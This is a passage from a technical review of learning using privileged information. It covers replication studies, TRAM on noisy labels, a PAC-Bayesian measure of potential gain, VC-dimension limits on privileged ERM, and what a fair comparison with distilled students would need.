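These conditions favour privileged information. Labels were extremely scarce, since fewer than one in ten training queries had even one relevant result, and the advantage over distillation without privileged features grew as labels became scarcer. For every method, the researchers reported the result from whichever of 100 rounds of training scored best on the test data. This needn't favour any one method, but it makes the exact sizes of the gains less reliable.

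### Re-running the published experiments

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) offer the most sceptical assessment. They examine the assumptions behind the existing theory and argue that it gives little reason to expect privileged information to help.

The assumptions are demanding. As Yang and colleagues summarise them, Pechyony and Vapnik's faster rate requires that the privileged features alone can express the best classifier. The rate in Lopez-Paz and colleagues' paper requires the teacher to come from a much simpler class of models than the student. Collier and colleagues prove that privileged features help in a linear model, but assume the learner knows the average privileged features for any given x.

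Provodin and colleagues then re-ran Lopez-Paz and colleagues' simulations, as well as their tests on handwritten digits and the robot arm. They also re-ran Collier and colleagues' method, TRAM, which trains a network with shared early layers and two outputs. One output also receives the privileged features, and only its errors adjust the shared layers. The other output, which is the one people deploy, learns to predict from the shared layers alone.

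Their controls included training the models for longer, using larger samples, and replacing the privileged features or the teacher with zeros. They concluded that the apparent gains earlier researchers had credited to privileged information often came from anomalies in the datasets or changes in the model's design.

Provodin and colleagues also tested current methods on new data, including an e-commerce dataset called Repeat Buyers. Online shops routinely have privileged information. For example, a click on a product helps predict a purchase, but the shop doesn't know about the click when it decides what to display. The researchers report that the methods failed to transfer knowledge effectively on this dataset and three others.

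Replacing the privileged features with zeros is the most informative of these controls. If TRAM does equally well with zeros, the gain must come from its extra output or its way of training the shared layers. Testing on larger samples is less informative, because a real gain in learning speed should also disappear as data accumulate, and a hospital with 200 patients would still want that gain. Longer training ranks between the two, since it shows whether the original comparison stopped the ordinary student too early.

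### When the training labels are wrong

TRAM was designed for cases such as a photograph-labelling task in which one annotator answers at random. A network given the annotators' identities as privileged information can learn to discount that person's labels, which it would otherwise have to treat as evidence about the photographs.

One study tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by online workers, and used each worker's identity, reaction time and experience as privileged information. In its other test, 16 trained networks and a "malicious" annotator that chose classes at random relabelled ImageNet.

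| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10H | Relabelled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Distillation, teacher without privileged features | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| Distillation, teacher with privileged features | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8 | 73.8 |

Distillation with privileged features gained 1.0 point on ImageNet, but distillation without them gained 0.9. A reader who compared only the first and fourth rows would credit the whole point to privileged information. The combined method beats both kinds of distillation by more than a point, but it also uses TRAM's architecture, which may account for some of the gain. Running it with the privileged features set to zero would show how much the architecture contributes.

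*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that the content of the privileged features can matter. The researchers tuned each method by a systematic search and averaged the results over five runs. In one set of tests, they changed only a method's privileged features. The results below are for TRAM on three datasets with many wrong labels.

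| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | Relabelled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.0 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| TRAM with real annotation records | 64.9 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| TRAM with a flag for each wrong label | 63.3 | 87.9 | 53.6 |
| TRAM with the given label, only where it is wrong | 67.8 | 89.3 | 56.5 |
| TRAM with the given label for every example | 38.3 | 48.9 | 41.0 |

The architecture hardly changes from row to row, so it can't explain these differences. On CIFAR-10N, annotation records averaged over batches of photographs didn't help, but a precise flag for wrong labels added over 7 points. The researchers attribute this to the network memorising the wrong labels through the privileged features, which keeps those labels from distorting what the shared layers learn about photographs. If the privileged features also predict the correct labels, the network relies on them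 for those too and learns too little from the photographs.

Wrong labels are also an exception to the rule that the benefit of privileged information fades with more data. If annotators consistently label certain parrots as hawks, an ordinary learner will reproduce the mistake however many photographs it gets. Privileged information can still help if it exposes the mistake.

These results don't carry over easily to a checklist trained with an embedding. An embedding that predicts the class well is more like the last row of the table than the flag for wrong labels. TRAM also works by improving shared layers, which a weighted sum of ten named items doesn't have. Training would still fit the ten weights to the ordinary labels, so TRAM would produce the same checklist as training without privileged features. Collier and colleagues also found that TRAM helps only when the network is large enough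 to memorise wrong labels, and a ten-item checklist is too small to do that.

Distillation, which can train a checklist, did much worse in the later study. On the relabelled ImageNet, it scored 51.0% when the teacher had real annotation records and 50.2% when the teacher had no privileged features. On CIFAR-10H, it scored 45.4% with the records and 47.9% without privileged features, both well below ordinary training.

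### Estimating the possible gain in advance

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, are more optimistic. They separate the potential of privileged information, which is what a model could gain if it still had the information after deployment, from the part of that gain that remains without it.

In PAC-Bayesian theory, a learner starts with a prior π, a set of weights over possible rules chosen before seeing the data, and ends with new weights ρ. With probability at least 1 − ε, the average true error under ρ is below a limit that increases with

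average training error + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε)) / λ.

KL measures how far the weights have moved from the prior, and λ sets how strongly the learner responds to training errors. The limit is lowest when the learner multiplies each rule's prior weight by e^(−λr), where r is the rule's training error, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This lowest limit depends on the data only through Z, the prior average of e^(−λr), and falls as Z grows.

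Let Z* be the same average for rules that also use the privileged features. The potential is

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z.

To deploy a privileged rule, a fixed procedure has to convert it into one that uses only ordinary features. Let D be the average rise in training error from this conversion. The deployed model is sure to have a lower error limit than an ordinary model if

ΔZ > λD.

In the texture example, suppose the privileged rules are "follow the texture" and "reverse it", with equal prior weight, and the conversion replaces the texture with the attribute. With λ = 10 and training errors equal to the true error rates, Z* is ½(e^−0.5 + e^−9.5) = 0.303 and Z is ½(e^−2 + e^−8) = 0.068, so ΔZ is 1.498. The conversion raises the error of the favoured rule from 5% to 20%, which makes λD almost exactly 1.500. The condition narrowly fails because the loss from deployment cancels the large potential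 gain from privileged information.

Bokov and colleagues tested ΔZ in two small experiments. In the first, a model had to describe two overlapping clouds of points from only eight observations, and the privileged information was which cloud each point came from. Across degrees of overlap, ΔZ correlated at 0.911 with the improvement on test data. In the second, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 points, some close to the boundary and mislabelled. The privileged feature was a noisy measure of each point's distance from the boundary. As the researchers made this measure noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy both shrank towards zero.

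These results are good evidence that privileged information can help when training data are very scarce and it resolves an ambiguity or identifies unreliable labels. They are weaker evidence about deep features. In both experiments, the deployed model kept the same parameters as the privileged one, so nothing was lost in conversion, whereas converting an embedding is the main difficulty. The theory also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, but the loss used in the experiments had none. Bokov and colleagues therefore treat ΔZ in the experiments as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. ΔZ may also be hard to compute for large models.

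### A limit on the size of the privileged features

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, studied privileged empirical risk minimization, a method that Pechyony and Vapnik had proposed. In its simplest form, the method chooses a rule on the ordinary features together with a function of the privileged features that marks training examples to ignore. It minimises the number of examples that are either ignored or misclassified.

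The joint search has more freedom than a search for the rule alone. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules and d* that of the marking functions. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the combination has VC dimension d + d*. Sharoni and Sabato give a counterexample in which d and d* are equal and the combination has VC dimension 3d. They prove that the VC dimension of the combination is always at most about 13.8(d + d* + 1).

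They then compared the standard guarantee for ordinary training with the one that they derived for the privileged method. The privileged guarantee can match or beat the ordinary one only if

d* ≤ 2.25d,

apart from a term that vanishes as the sample or the dimensions grow. A weighted sum of ten checklist items with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 11, so d* could be at most about 24. A linear function of a 2,048-number embedding has a VC dimension of 2,049, more than 80 times too large. Even with 112 bird attributes, the limit would be 254. Someone could compress the embedding first, but might lose the cues that made it useful.

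Deep features may still help, because both guarantees are worst-case upper limits and the method may do well on real data even when its guarantee is poor. The analysis also covers only one algorithm and counts only right and wrong answers. SVM+ penalizes steep slack functions, which can restrain a large embedding in a way that VC dimension doesn't measure. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information might also make a good rule easier to compute, for example by identifying outliers. But this theory doesn't provide a guarantee in advance for a short checklist and a full embedding.

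### What a fair test would need

A fair test should keep the student's named inputs, permitted form and size limit the same throughout. Otherwise, a more flexible student could gain accuracy for reasons unrelated to its teacher, as with knowledge transfer through decision trees. For concept models, the concept scores must also stay the same, or the student may gain accuracy through leakage.

The distilled and ordinary students also need equal tuning. Generalized distillation adds two settings, the temperature and the weight on the soft labels. Trying five values of each gives 25 distilled students. If all were equally good and their validation scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would look about a point better than average. The ordinary student should get as many attempts, including different penalties on its weights, and the final comparison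 should use data not used to choose the settings.

The control researchers most often need to add is a teacher without privileged features. For a checklist, this could be an explainable boosting machine trained on the same ten items. For CBM-Suite, it could be a strong classifier trained on the concept scores alone. The difference between this teacher's student and the privileged teacher's student is the part of the gain that comes from the embedding. TRAM has no separate teacher, so the equivalent control is to run it with zeros in place of the privileged features.

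The test should cover several training-set sizes, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with repeated samples at each size. If the embedding speeds up learning, the two students should differ most at the smaller sizes and then converge. A gap that stays the same at every size would be suspicious unless many labels are wrong.
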